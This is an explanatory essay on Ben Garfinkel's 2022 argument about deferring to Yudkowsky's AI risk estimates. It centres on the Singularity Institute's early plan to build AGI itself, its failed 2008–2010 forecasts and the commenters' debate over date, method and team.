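# Garfinkel on the Singularity Institute's early plan to build AGI itself

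## What did Garfinkel argue, and why did he cite the plan?

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American writer and researcher who has argued for some twenty years that advanced artificial intelligence could wipe out humanity. In 2000 he co-founded a small non-profit, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. The institute at first planned to build an artificial general intelligence (AGI) itself, meaning an AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do. In about 2001 Yudkowsky expected his own team to produce a smarter-than-human AGI, probably by 2010, but it never did. In 2022 Ben Garfinkel, who studies the governance of AI, cited that forecast as a reason not to give extra weight to Yudkowsky's current estimates of AI risk.

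Garfinkel published the argument on 19 June 2022 as *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a post on the EA Forum, where members of the effective altruism movement discuss how to do the most good. He was then running the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation that had left the University of Oxford the year before. He signed GovAI's review of 2021 as Acting Director, and its *Team* page now lists him as Executive Director. He also researches methods for forecasting risks from technology, according to the Oxford Martin School's profile *Ben Garfinkel*.

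Yudkowsky's essay "Death with Dignity", published on the discussion site LessWrong in April 2022, prompted Garfinkel's post. Yudkowsky had begun to say in public that misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals at odds with what people want, was virtually certain to kill everyone on Earth, so people could hope only to "die with dignity". Garfinkel thought a decent number of people were now more frightened than they needed to be. He suspected that Yudkowsky's standing had added to their fear, beyond the effect of his arguments.

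### The thesis

Deferring to someone means giving weight to a conclusion because that person holds it, apart from any arguments for it. For example, a patient defers to her doctor when she takes a pill on the doctor's word without reading the trials. Here people are deferring to a credence, which is the probability a person assigns to a claim. A forecaster who thinks there is a 70% chance of rain tomorrow has a credence of 70% in rain.

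Garfinkel calls deference reasonable, especially for people who don't yet know much about AI. He also grants that Yudkowsky has probably spent more time thinking about AI risk than anyone else and that, along with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, he did most to develop and popularise the concern. Garfinkel argues only that, when people estimate the size of the risk, they should defer to Yudkowsky no more than they would to any other intelligent person who has thought about AI risk for a long time.

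This matters more when the estimates are far apart. Suppose nine well-informed people put the risk at 3% and a tenth puts it at 99% (the numbers are invented). A newcomer who weights all ten equally arrives at about 13%, while one who gives the tenth person half of the total weight arrives at 51%. In a footnote, Garfinkel leans towards something like the equal average, giving a lot of weight to the typical view among smart people who have spent a reasonable amount of time on the subject. He then criticizes this approach himself, because different people deserve different weights and those who choose to think about AI risk may be disposed to overestimate it.

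Even if Garfinkel is right, much of the case for concern about misaligned AI remains. He says that Yudkowsky's arguments are well worth reading and reflecting on, and that many other experts are very concerned too. He thinks misaligned AI deserves extremely serious attention, plausibly more than any other existential risk (a risk of human extinction or of some comparably permanent disaster). He puts the existential risk from misaligned AI this century in the low to mid single digits per cent, an estimate he describes as volatile and still extremely high in absolute terms. He took a similar position in a 2020 interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, where he supported the continued growth of AI safety as a field but wanted the arguments "much more sussed out" before he would urge people in other good lines of work to switch into it.

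The disagreement is over whether the risk is in the single digits or nearly 100%, and Garfinkel thinks overestimating it does practical harm. If a community wrongly comes to believe that AI will almost certainly kill everyone soon, it will neglect other risks, including other risks from AI. Its members will suffer anxiety and alienation. Outsiders may find it irrational or cultish, which makes it harder to recruit people to work on the problem. He worries most about newcomers, who may not know how widely opinion in the field varies, and about what he calls deference cascades, in which people adopt Yudkowsky's estimate by deferring to others who deferred to him.

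### Six examples

The case for the thesis rests on Yudkowsky's track record, meaning his past predictions, how they turned out, and how well he had justified them. Garfinkel calls the record at best fairly mixed and sees in it some tendency to express dramatic views with excessive confidence. Excessive confidence is a failure of calibration, the match between a person's stated credences and how often such claims come true. For example, someone whose 90% claims come true only 60% of the time is overconfident. Garfinkel needs a pattern rather than a single miss to show this, because even a perfectly calibrated person is wrong about three in ten of the things she holds at 70%.

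He gives six examples: a 1999 forecast that transformative nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms) would arrive by 2010 and by default destroy humanity; the plan to build AGI; the view, in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, that one small project would make a sudden leap in AI with little computing power; treating early arguments for AI risk as close to decisive; relying heavily on "coherence arguments", which draw conclusions about advanced AI from a theorem about rational choice; and failing to take these mistakes into account in public.

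Garfinkel lists the nanotechnology forecast and the AGI plan as "fairly clearcut examples", meaning predictions that have already failed. He calls the debate with Hanson, the early risk arguments and the coherence arguments "somewhat disputable", because events have not settled them and a reader must first accept his criticisms. The AGI plan therefore matters more to his case than its length in the post suggests, since it is the only one of the six examples that is a prediction about AI and had clearly failed. The nanotechnology forecast concerned a different technology, and Garfinkel concedes that it might be unfair to bring up something Yudkowsky wrote at around twenty. The disputable examples do concern AI, but nobody could tell in 2022 whether they were right.

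The plan and the nanotechnology forecast are less independent than listing them as separate examples implies. As Garfinkel understands the history, fear of nanotechnology was a substantial part of why the institute was founded, because its founders thought the only way to manage the danger was to build a superintelligence with the right goals quickly enough. Both of the clear failures therefore came from one set of beliefs, and a reader who treats them as fully separate counts some of the same evidence twice.

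### The argument from the plan

Garfinkel's passage on the plan is short and leaves some of the reasoning unstated. Written out in full, it goes roughly as follows.

1. In 2001, and possibly later, Yudkowsky believed that his small team could develop an AI that would surpass human intelligence at some point from 2005 to 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". (A fact about documents.)
2. Between about 2000 and 2005 he wrote a good deal of technical and conceptual material in pursuit of this goal, and he was very confident of its value. (The work is a matter of record. The confidence is Garfinkel's impression, though he quotes passages that support it.)
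3. No such AI had appeared by 2010, or by 2020. (A fact about the world.)
4. The technical work has had little clear usefulness for the development of AI. (Garfinkel's impression.)
5. So Yudkowsky has held short timelines for AI, meaning beliefs that it would arrive soon, that turned out to be wrong. (An inference, but a very short one.)
6. So he has also held a very confident inside view about the path to AGI that, at least seemingly, turned out to be wrong. (An inference.)
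7. More generally, he may have a record of overestimating or overstating the quality of his insights into AI. (An inference from a few cases to a habit.)
8. Habits of this kind tend to last, so this one probably affects his near-certainty in 2022. (An inference.)
9. So his estimate of AI risk deserves no more weight than that of any other smart person who has thought about the subject for a long time. (The conclusion, which Garfinkel draws from all six examples together.)

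Steps 5 to 7 are the three lessons that Garfinkel himself lists. An inside view is a person's judgement based on her own model of how something works, before she adjusts for what others think. For example, an investor might study a company and conclude that its shares are worth twice their price, before considering why others are selling.

The factual premise of Garfinkel's argument is well supported. He writes only that Yudkowsky "apparently" believed the 2001 forecast, but Yudkowsky's mailing-list messages remove most of the doubt. In *Re: What's in store for 2008?*, sent in January 2001, Yudkowsky (2001) defended a date of 2008, with a range up to 2020, partly by saying he had worked out how to build the AI himself. A year later, in *Re: When Singularity?*, Yudkowsky (2002) gave a range of 2005 to 2020 for the Singularity (the point at which smarter-than-human intelligence takes over the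 pace of change), with 2008 to 2015 more likely. *The Plan to Singularity*, written before the institute existed, had a target date of 2010. Garfinkel's heading for the example, which refers to a "substantial chance" of AGI before 2010, is if anything milder than the forecast he quotes beneath it. Even 2020, the latest date in Yudkowsky's ranges, had passed by the time Garfinkel wrote.

Showing that the route was wrong is harder than showing that the date was wrong. A team can miss its deadline because its theory is mistaken or because it never finds the money or staff to test the theory. To argue that the inside view failed, Garfinkel therefore needs evidence about the technical work itself, and he cites three pieces of it. The first is Flare, a programming language that the institute wanted for writing a "seed AI", an AI that would improve its own design until it surpassed human intelligence.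 The other two are Yudkowsky's design document "Coding a Transhuman AI" and his paper "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence". On Garfinkel's reading, Yudkowsky thought by 2005 that a variation on the paper's framework would let a very small team create AGI.

Garfinkel says that he knows of no promising later work that builds on the design document, and that its author does not seem to have had machine learning in mind, the approach in which a system learns from data instead of following rules that programmers wrote by hand. Both points are indirect evidence about the document's quality. They count for something, because twenty years is a long time for a useful idea about AI to go unused, but they don't show where the reasoning failed. Yudkowsky's own website has better evidence. In a note there, apparently from about 2006, he wrote that he no longer considered the theory in "Levels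 of Organization" useful for building AI. This supports Garfinkel's doubts about the work. It also means that Yudkowsky had publicly given up one of his theories some sixteen years before the post, although by 2005 he was already planning to use a successor to it, which the note does not cover.

Garfinkel explains most directly why a forecast from 2001 should count against an estimate from 2022 when he discusses nanotechnology, and his reasoning also applies to the plan. He says that twenty isn't all that young. He knows many people in their early twenties and expects their current styles of thought to predict their later ones, even as the quality of their work improves. He also finds the old belief about nanotechnology strikingly similar to the present one about AI, since in both cases Yudkowsky held an unusually high credence in near-term doom from an emerging technology. The AGI plan fits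 that pattern less well because it was a hopeful forecast about what Yudkowsky's own team could do, but it shares the 2022 estimate's confidence and early date.

Garfinkel returns to the plan in his sixth example. Yudkowsky has disavowed his work from before 2003 and has written about his early mistakes, but Garfinkel recalls those writings as an account of why Yudkowsky took so long to become extremely concerned about misaligned AI. As Garfinkel remembers it, Yudkowsky mainly faults the old AGI plans for ignoring how hard and how important it is to give an AI the right goals. Garfinkel instead objects that Yudkowsky was wrong about how AGI could be built and how soon. Garfinkel says he would trust Yudkowsky's present judgement more if he had seen Yudkowsky take that error into account.

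### Caveats in the post

Garfinkel calls the examples "cherry-picked" and says that a fuller survey would surely give a better impression of Yudkowsky. He defends the method by saying that Yudkowsky is already very highly respected and often draws attention to his own successful predictions. A handful of bad predictions, however they were chosen, is enough to support Garfinkel's claim that Yudkowsky's record is mixed. But the selection weakens his claim that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, because that depends on how often the bad predictions occur, and a list of failures alone can't establish the rate. Garfinkel also compares Yudkowsky with other people who have thought hard about AI risk, but he doesn't examine their records, and he says he is making no claim about the quality of his own.

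Yudkowsky did not have time to review the post before it went up. Garfinkel put the chance that he would eventually want to correct something in it at about 50%, partly because he was summarising long pieces that he had not fully read, or had not read for more than a year. This affects the AGI plan more than most of the other examples. He had not evaluated the work on Flare, had only skimmed "Coding a Transhuman AI" (which he admits is "to my discredit"), and had not properly read "Levels of Organization". He also allows that someone other than Yudkowsky may have written the boastful description he quotes. These gaps do not affect the evidence from the failed dates, but they do mean that when Garfinkel suggests Yudkowsky overrated his own insights into AI, he is judging those insights mostly by what became of them.

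## What did the institute plan to build, and how sure was it?

Yudkowsky published *The Plan to Singularity* on 1 January 2000, almost seven months before he founded the institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins. He proposed to build a seed AI that would start out less intelligent than a person and improve itself. He set 2010 as the target date and said 2005 would be better.

Both dates were targets, not forecasts. Yudkowsky wrote in *The Plan to Singularity* that he was "not projecting the course of the future, but describing how to change it", and that 2010 was not the most likely date. A target is the date by which someone wants something done, while a forecast is the date when it will probably happen, so a forecast may still be right if the target is missed. Yudkowsky's forecast was much later than his target. In 1999 he had called 2020 the most realistic estimate for a seed AI to surpass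 humanity. Yudkowsky (2000) also qualified the target with "assuming we get started soon" in *SITE*, the mailing-list message that announced the plan.

He chose the earlier date because he was afraid of nanotechnology. In 1999 he expected a nanotechnology war before 2015, so an AI built in 2020 would come too late. In the plan he defined failure as any event that sterilised the Earth and destroyed all intelligent life in the solar system. He accepted that both technologies might develop more slowly than he feared, but he didn't think anyone could count on having until 2020. Building AI first looked safer to him then than it did later. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a dated history of the organisation, places his realisation that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality between 2000 and 2003.

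### From an industry to a private team

In January 2000 Yudkowsky thought that a mind was too complex for any single project with a realistic budget, so he wanted to spread the work across as many programmers as possible. Volunteers would write the core of the AI as open-source software (code that anyone may use and improve), as they had done with the Linux operating system. Early versions would help programmers find bugs and write software more cheaply, giving companies a commercial reason to adopt the system and add to it. The institute would begin with one or two full-time developers and grow to a couple of dozen people if it found a major sponsor. Yudkowsky also expected opposition and wanted the project to be ready to evade AI regulation by moving abroad or, if necessary, going underground.

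According to Timelines, he marked large parts of this plan obsolete on 1 September 2000. He had by then written a second version of his design document, "Coding a Transhuman AI", and thought that a seed AI might take far fewer resources than he had supposed. He now planned for a private research team to build it in three stages, perhaps without any AI industry. He kept the January plan as a fallback in case the problem proved harder than he expected.

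Yudkowsky explained his new optimism in the January 2001 message in which he defended a date of 2008. He believed he could build an AI that would run on a Beowulf network, a cluster of ordinary computers linked together. He had also cut his estimate of the computing power needed for human-level intelligence by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. He argued that the brain's components run at only about 200 cycles a second, so the brain has to use enormous numbers of them side by side to do what a fast processor could do one step after another. Even a spreadsheet would need massively parallel hardware if each processor ran that slowly. If he was right, much of the brain's apparent computing power only makes up for its slow parts, and an AI could do without it.

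Samantha Atkins, another member of the mailing list, asked Yudkowsky for evidence, a design and a plan for funding and staff. He replied, "I said I thought I knew how to do it", and added that he had not claimed to have written it down. On the computing estimate, he said his responsibility was to pick the argument that seemed best, peer-reviewed or not, and make his best guess from it. He said that before work could start, the institute needed tax-exempt status and somebody had to work out the design in enough detail for engineers to use. The institute then had to raise money and find the engineers. So when he gave 2008 as his date, the project had no engineers and no design that engineers could have followed.

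### The forecast of 2001

The forecast that Garfinkel quotes, for 2008 or 2010 within a range of 2005 to 2020, seems to come from the same period. He dates it to 2001, and its phrase "our final-stage AI" fits that date, since it presumably means the last of the three stages that the private team was to build.

The institute called these dates its "best guess", so they were a forecast. In about two years, the date Yudkowsky considered realistic had moved from 2020 to around 2010, the date he had earlier picked because he thought the world needed it. He gave technical reasons for the change, so the coincidence doesn't prove wishful thinking. But those reasons were his own ideas, and nobody had yet tried to build anything with them.

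Garfinkel's quotation leaves out the next sentence, in which the institute said that, as always with basic research, the date was "only a guess, and heavily contingent on funding levels". The forecast was therefore partly conditional. To illustrate with invented numbers, since the institute gave none, suppose the team had a 40% chance of getting good funding, a 50% chance of succeeding by 2010 if it did, and almost no chance otherwise. Its overall chance of success by 2010 would then be about 20%. That is still a large chance for a new non-profit to build the most powerful technology in history within a decade, so the "substantial chance" in Garfinkel's heading is accurate even with the caveat. The heading summarizes the institute's position more fairly than the shortened quotation beneath it.

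Yudkowsky explained in 2002 that he had started with the years he thought most likely and widened the range until the Singularity didn't seem very likely to fall outside it. He therefore thought the Singularity was unlikely to arrive after 2020, though he gave no percentage.

Both caveats concern the schedule, and neither raises the possibility that the design was mistaken and that no amount of money would make it work. Yudkowsky had also been surer of success than of the date in the original plan. He conceded that a couple of dozen staff might not be enough to finish by 2005 or 2010, but wrote that "given unlimited time, we can probably get all the way to the Singularity". The caveats are good evidence that he wasn't certain about 2010, but they are a much weaker answer to Garfinkel's complaint about his confidence in the path to AGI.

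### How the AI was supposed to work

The first program in the original plan, which Yudkowsky called Chrystalyn, most clearly shows the kind of AI he had in mind. It would consist of "domdules", short for domain modules, each handling one subject. A domdule would represent things in its subject, notice simple facts about them, understand how those facts related to the program's goals, and invent designs to achieve a goal.

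In Yudkowsky's example of a program that analyses a company's cash flow, a programmer would write data structures to represent the accounts, and then small routines to detect simple facts about them, such as that a customer always pays late. Each routine would have a meaning that a person could read. General-purpose modules for goals, causes and similarities would then reason with these facts. Another domdule, for source code, would let the AI work on programs, and eventually on its own code. Yudkowsky's model was Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that combined general rules of thumb with models of particular subjects and had promising results in game-playing and chip design. Yudkowsky called it the best existing example of any AI, and hoped at least to match it.

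Chrystalyn was only a first step, and Yudkowsky described it as "simply an idea" that he would need at least a month to turn into a design. The full seed AI, Elisson, would also learn new subjects on its own and change its own architecture. "Coding a Transhuman AI" described Elisson and was supposed to set out all the components of a complete mind. Yudkowsky first published it in 1998 and had revised it to version 2.2 by September 2000. His move to a private team depended on this document, but four months later his list of steps still included turning the design into something engineers could use.

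"Levels of Organization in General Intelligence", usually shortened to LOGI, was his next major statement of the theory. He announced a draft in April 2002, and it later appeared as a chapter in *Artificial General Intelligence*, a book edited by Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin. He divided a mind into five levels. The lowest is code, which has roughly the role of neurons in a brain. The second is sensory modalities, built-in systems for perceiving and picturing some domain, as the visual cortex does for sight. The other three are concepts, which the mind forms from what it perceives; thoughts, which combine concepts; and deliberation, in which the mind strings thoughts together to plan and solve problems.

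The developers of a modern neural network, by contrast, choose its layout and a measure of its errors, and a training procedure then adjusts a huge number of numerical weights to reduce those errors. Nobody writes a routine for noticing late payments, and if the network learns to notice them, its developers may not be able to find the weights responsible. LOGI's approach also left room for learning, but its designers had to understand how a mind divides into parts before they could build one. This made theory the main obstacle, and a few very talented people can hope to overcome a theoretical obstacle without much money or hardware. Much of Yudkowsky's confidence in a small team followed from this view.

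Flare, the institute's programming language, was meant to make such a mind easier to write. A Flare program, its data and eventually its running state would all be in XML, a text format that makes it easy to attach labels to anything. Yudkowsky thought people reason by noting arbitrary facts about things, and he wanted a language in which programs could do the same. In January 2000 he had half a megabyte of notes and no finished design, and he apologised for "aggravated vaporware" (vaporware is software promoted before it exists). The institute formally launched the project in July 2001 under Dmitriy Myshkin, promising "concepts in Flare that have never been seen before" in the documentation, and cancelled it in 2003. *Singularity Institute* (2011), an encyclopaedia-style history, attributes the cancellation to a greater focus on Friendly AI, Yudkowsky's name for an advanced AI whose goals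 are reliably good for people.

Flare's cancellation is weak evidence against the theory of AI behind it, because Yudkowsky had planned to write Chrystalyn in Python and didn't expect to need Flare until later. The documentation, if he wrote it, is better evidence for Garfinkel's suspicion that Yudkowsky overstated the quality of his insights.

### Why a small team?

At the start of 2000, Yudkowsky thought building AGI would take an industry. By September he thought a private team could do it, and a few years later, a handful of people. He described the people he wanted in a recruiting page, "So You Want to be a Seed AI Programmer", which Garfinkel dates to 2005 at the latest. He wrote that LOGI's successor would save time and might let the project "get by with fewer people", as long as they were brilliant. He knew people who had understood LOGI at the first attempt but who, in his view,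 still lacked the ability to work on an AI project.

The claim on the recruiting page is hedged, since the project only *might* need fewer people. But Yudkowsky also described the new theory as considerably deeper than the version of LOGI that was online, so an outsider judging whether a tiny team could build AGI had to take his word for the most important part.

The institute completed the first of Yudkowsky's steps in April 2001, when it began accepting tax-deductible donations. His notice, published by the Foresight Institute as *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, described its current work as analysing seed AI and Friendly AI. The institute had trouble finding even a few people. Two years later he told a mailing list that it needed an executive director and "extremely bright programmers", whom he hoped to attract by writing a book on rationality. Timelines presumes that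 this book became the Sequences, the series of essays from which LessWrong grew, so the institute's most widely read work may have started partly as a way to recruit people for the AI project.

Given this record, the missed date is weaker evidence against the theory, because the institute may never have had the engineers to test it. Yudkowsky's forecast did depend on money, and the institute seems to have had little. In the winter of 2005 to 2006, it ran a fundraiser in which the investor Peter Thiel matched donations up to $100,000. But a shortage of staff can't be the whole explanation, because Yudkowsky gave up LOGI as a basis for building AI by about 2006. At least one of the theories would therefore probably have failed even with a full team.

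### How long did the aim last?

Timelines records that the official purpose in the institute's tax filings changed gradually. From 2000 to 2006 it was to "create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". From 2007 to 2009 the institute still meant to develop a safe AGI, but it also wanted to support research and foster a community of researchers. In 2010 the first aim became to develop "the theory and particulars" of safe self-improving AI. The statement adopted in 2013 starts with research, public awareness and advice, and ends with building a smarter-than-human AI "as necessary".

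The institute did help start one AGI project that produced code. In 2008 it gave a grant to OpenCog, an open-source system based on software from Goertzel's company Novamente, and Goertzel directed the institute's work on it. Google paid for 11 interns that summer. The institute later gave OpenCog less priority, and Goertzel stepped down as the institute's research director in 2010. The project provides little evidence about Yudkowsky's theories, because the designs came from Goertzel's company. In April 2013 MIRI announced that it would do less public outreach and focus on the mathematics of Friendly AI.

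People who followed MIRI closely disagree about how seriously it still meant to build the AI by then. Wei Dai (2025), in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, treats building "a world-altering Friendly AI" as MIRI's plan in about 2013. He cites a passage from around that time, according to which Yudkowsky usually talked about MIRI "or at least, a functional equivalent" creating the AI. One commenter, who had spent several hours a week with MIRI researchers for about a decade, remembered a different strategy: work on the technical problem, build up a research field, and improve the judgement of the people who would make the big decisions. After rereading the old discussions, the commenter was more convinced that building the AI had been a real option. The mission statements fit that revised view best. By 2013 MIRI had stopped treating construction as its first task, but it hadn't ruled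 it out.

If Dai is even partly right, it is harder to dismiss the plan as something Yudkowsky believed at 21. The early dates and theories are from his twenties, but he seems to have hoped until he was at least 33 that his own organisation, or one like it, would build the decisive AI.

Dai's complaint also differs from Garfinkel's. He thinks the institute should not have tried to build a Friendly AI even if it could have, and that people could have seen this at the time without knowing how hard the technical problem was. The AI's values would have depended on the institute's own novel theory of ethics. Success would have put enormous power in the hands of a small group that most of the world wouldn't have trusted with it. And a small team could never have been confident that it had found every hidden danger. A careful team would therefore never have switched the AI on, which would have made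 the work pointless, and switching it on anyway would have been reckless. Dai had been making a version of this argument since 2004, when he urged the institute to put more resources into publicising the dangers of unsafe AI and to study ways of increasing human intelligence instead.

A commenter who set out to argue the other side replied that anyone building a superintelligence would face these problems, so the plan could be terrible and still be better than leaving the job to somebody else. That reply works only if somebody was going to build one anyway. Dai didn't accept that, and wanted to delay AI until there were more exceptionally intelligent people to work on it. The commenter doubted this would help, since existing geniuses had done more to advance dangerous AI than to make it safe.

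Dai also holds the plan partly responsible for the race to build AGI, because it predictably inspired others, including DeepMind and OpenAI, to join. He notes that Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, first encountered the idea of AGI in a talk that Yudkowsky gave in 2000, and that Yudkowsky later introduced Legg to Thiel. The commenter is more convincing on this point, because Yudkowsky could have given the talk and made the introduction without planning to build an AI himself, and DeepMind took a very different technical approach from his.

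## Does the failed plan show poor judgement about AI?

The forecast Garfinkel quotes, that "our final-stage AI" would surpass humans around 2008 or 2010, combines predictions about when AGI would arrive, how it would be built and who would build it. Yudkowsky could have been wrong about the date but right about the method, or right about both even if another team built it first. Commenters on *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* defended the date reasonably well, the method partially, and the belief about the team hardly at all.

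### The date

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought Garfinkel had put too much weight on a sentence that the institute called a guess. He read the range of 2005 to 2020 as something like a 70% interval, meaning one that the forecaster thinks has a 70% chance of containing the answer, whereas Garfinkel's criticism suggests something closer to 90%. Habryka also thought that expecting AGI by 2020 was aggressive in 2000 but not crazy, because chips might have improved faster instead of slowing down, the field might have avoided a slump in funding and interest, and more talented people might have gone into it.

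The logarithmic score, a standard way to grade forecasts, shows how much the difference between 70% and 90% matters. It is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. A perfect score is zero, and worse forecasts get larger negative numbers. AGI did not arrive by 2020, so someone who had put 90% on AGI by then left 10% for the actual outcome and scores about -2.30. Someone at 70% scores -1.20, and a sceptic at 5% scores -0.05. These credences are only illustrative. Habryka's reading roughly halves the penalty, but Yudkowsky still scores much worse than the sceptic.

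Another commenter, writing in about 2023, in effect proposed a different test. The commenter treated 2020, the date Yudkowsky gave in 1999 for a seed AI, as Yudkowsky's median, and estimated that this implied a probability of perhaps 15% for 2025 to 2030, when the commenter thought AGI was most likely to arrive. The commenter thought almost everyone else in 1999 would have given those years 0%, and the more rational people perhaps 1%. If AGI does arrive in that window, the log score is -1.90 for 15% and -4.61 for 1%, so Yudkowsky beats the person who said 1% by about 2.7. If it doesn't, he loses to that person by only about 0.15.

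The tests rank people in opposite orders because "AGI by 2020" gives a good score to anyone who thought AGI was far away, including people who thought it would never come or had never considered it. Those people score very badly on the later window because they gave it almost no probability. An early miss lowers a forecaster's score much less on this test, because the score depends on how much probability they left for the right years.

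But the later window improves the score of Yudkowsky's 1999 forecast more than that of the forecast he held while planning to build AGI. By 2001, as he grew more optimistic about his own design, 2020 had moved from his central estimate to the far end of his range. If he put 70% inside the range, he had at most 30% for everything after 2020. If a fifth of that 30% fell between 2025 and 2030, he would have given those years 6%, and his lead over the person with 1% would shrink from 2.7 to 1.8. He would also do worse on the 2020 test than he would have done with a median of 2020.

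The contemporaries in this comparison are also hypothetical, since the commenter cited no survey. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist who has followed Yudkowsky's work since about 2003, supports the general picture and remembers AI researchers of the 1990s casually putting AGI centuries away. But some of Yudkowsky's peers had thought about the subject. Another commenter in the same thread found a message from December 1998 in which Nick Bostrom explained to Yudkowsky that a highly intelligent AI need not have any motive to act morally. Doing better than people who had never thought about AGI is a low standard, and Garfinkel was comparing Yudkowsky with people who had thought about it.

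Garfinkel responded to a related argument, that many people later moved towards Yudkowsky's views on AI risk. He gave the example of someone who said in 2020 that there was a 50% chance of full-scale nuclear war within five years. When Russia invaded Ukraine, most people raised their own estimates, but they stayed much closer to zero than to 50%. That wouldn't show that this person was better calibrated than they were. In reflections he later posted under *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel added that one way to be early is to be overconfident. I think the same applies to dates. Yudkowsky deserves real credit for noticing that AGI mattered when most people dismissed it, but that is weak evidence about whether 2010 was a sensible guess.

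### The route

Gwern had found the premise of Flare "ludicrous" at the time and was thankful that, as far as he could tell, almost nobody worked on it. If he is right, the institute at least didn't waste years on it.

Gwern defended LOGI, the theory of mind that Yudkowsky set out in 2002, much more firmly. He said Garfinkel was wrong to count it as a failure just because deep learning, the training of large neural networks, looks nothing like it. By Gwern's account, Yudkowsky had said that deep learning and evolutionary methods would be extremely dangerous when they worked and extremely hard to make safe enough, but never that they couldn't work. Yudkowsky had also said that safety would require designs whose behaviour people could prove things about. Gwern thought this view had held up well, because researchers still had no adequate way to specify human values for an AI.

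Garfinkel replied that nobody had built anything significant on LOGI in a decade and a half. He also saw no sign that LOGI had started a promising path that was just slower than deep learning. He'd had the impression that Yudkowsky once thought logical and probabilistic approaches were more powerful as well as safer, but he said he would trust Gwern's memory over his own.

Garfinkel may have conceded too much. Gwern's memories begin in about 2003, after the forecast and the first draft of LOGI. By then Yudkowsky had come to think that a superintelligence might not follow human morality, so safety could be a reason to prefer one design over another. In 2000 and 2001, he chose a design mainly because he thought it would work, and soon. Gwern defends the theory's claims about which AIs would be safe, but those claims could be right without giving anyone a way to build one by 2010, as the forecast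 required.

Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI and was speaking for himself, was more willing to count the route as a mistake. In his reply to Garfinkel, he said Yudkowsky should lose credit for not predicting the enormous success of deep learning, at least compared with Shane Legg of DeepMind and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. Bensinger thought Yudkowsky had put too much probability on finding a relatively clean, understandable approach to AGI and too little on finding a messy, brute-force one. He thought this had led Yudkowsky to underestimate how much computing power AGI would need and overestimate how much it would depend on an AI rewriting itself.

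This diagnosis largely explains the plan's early date and tiny team, since both followed from a wrong belief about what kind of problem AGI was. A few brilliant people might get to AGI quickly if they only need the right theory, but they have almost no chance if it takes enormous amounts of data and hardware. The error is less embarrassing because plenty of other people also failed to foresee deep learning's success, though most of them weren't asking donors to fund an alternative.

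Bensinger otherwise kept most of Yudkowsky's view, including a large, sharp jump in capability when AGI comes. The failure of LOGI doesn't settle the separate dispute over whether Yudkowsky or Robin Hanson did better in their 2008 debate about computing power and sudden progress.

### The team

Bensinger was harshest about the belief that the institute itself would succeed, which he minded more than the dates. He called it "very dumb" to think that its "very first unvetted idea" would pan out and lead to AGI. He said the original wording was much more hedged than Garfinkel's summary, but he still found it "foreseeably overconfident". He added that if Yudkowsky really did think his first idea was very likely to work, Garfinkel's criticism of his reasoning at the time was totally fair.

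Yudkowsky's team building AGI first was bound to be the least likely part of the forecast, because it could only happen if the other parts came true. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that he gave a 60% chance that anyone could build AGI by 2020, a 60% chance that his own approach would work if so, and a 60% chance that his team would get there first if both of those held. Each estimate is fairly confident for a new non-profit without engineers, but multiplied together they give only about 22%. He would have needed about 80% at every step to reach even odds.

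Habryka's defence of the date doesn't help much here. He argued that somebody might plausibly have built AGI by 2020, but the institute was predicting the progress of "our" AI. The changes he imagined, such as faster chips and more talent, would have helped every AI project, and probably the rich ones most. If AGI had come by 2020 for those reasons, a handful of people at a small charity would not have been the obvious candidates to build it.

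Bensinger defended the decision to try. He said that trying a strange new approach is often the best way to find out that it leads nowhere, and he didn't fault Yudkowsky for doing so at 21. Another commenter objected that Yudkowsky could have found out with less effort by learning more about AI and software development. I don't find that objection very strong, since nobody in 2001 had a working route to AGI that he could have learned. Still, someone can try something while thinking it will probably fail. A founder can sensibly start a company with a one in twenty chance of success, but she shouldn't tell her investors that it will probably succeed.

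Bensinger made one important exception. He faulted Yudkowsky for having been "totally wrong" at the time about how likely an AI was to turn out unfriendly. An experiment is a good way to learn when failure does little harm. In this case, little harm would have come from an AI that didn't work, but if it had worked, and Yudkowsky's later views about the danger are correct, the first trial could have killed everyone.

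Bensinger thinks Yudkowsky believed so few people could do it because he had a low opinion of the competition. Yudkowsky thought less of elites in business and science than he later did, and even less of AI as a field in the 1990s and 2000s. Bensinger suggested he may have considered the field closer to nutrition science than to chemistry in rigour and output. It is much easier to beat a small, neglected field where hardly anyone is trying new things than a competitive market where many capable people have already looked for the easy gains. A newcomer who expects to make fast progress in such a field therefore isn't necessarily arrogant.

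This is convincing as an account of how Yudkowsky reasoned, but less convincing as a justification, because it confuses being ahead of the field with being near the goal. If AI researchers had achieved little by 2000, a clever outsider might well have overtaken them, but their lack of progress was also a reason to think AGI was a long way off. Yudkowsky seems to have concluded that he could overtake the field, but not that AGI was far away.

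### Does an old, disowned error still count?

Habryka compared the early examples to somebody's old high-school essays. When another commenter objected that 20 is a normal age for a third-year university student, Habryka explained that he had mixed up the American and German school systems. Garfinkel's reply raised a bigger problem with the comparison. He was thinking of the nanotechnology forecast, and said that very few people in their late teens or early twenties decide that a new technology will probably kill everyone within a decade, start an organisation and spend years of their working lives on the threat. His reply applies at least as well to the AGI plan. A teenager's essay about nuclear power does no harm if it's wrong, and its author usually forgets it, but Yudkowsky worked on his theories for years and was still recruiting for a very small team in about 2005, when he was in his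 mid-twenties.

He has also disowned much of this work. On his website, he asks readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the writing of a different person with the same name. That covers the forecast Garfinkel quotes, but not the recruiting page or LOGI. In the note where he gave up LOGI as a way to build AI, he still called it a decent hypothesis about how human intelligence evolved.

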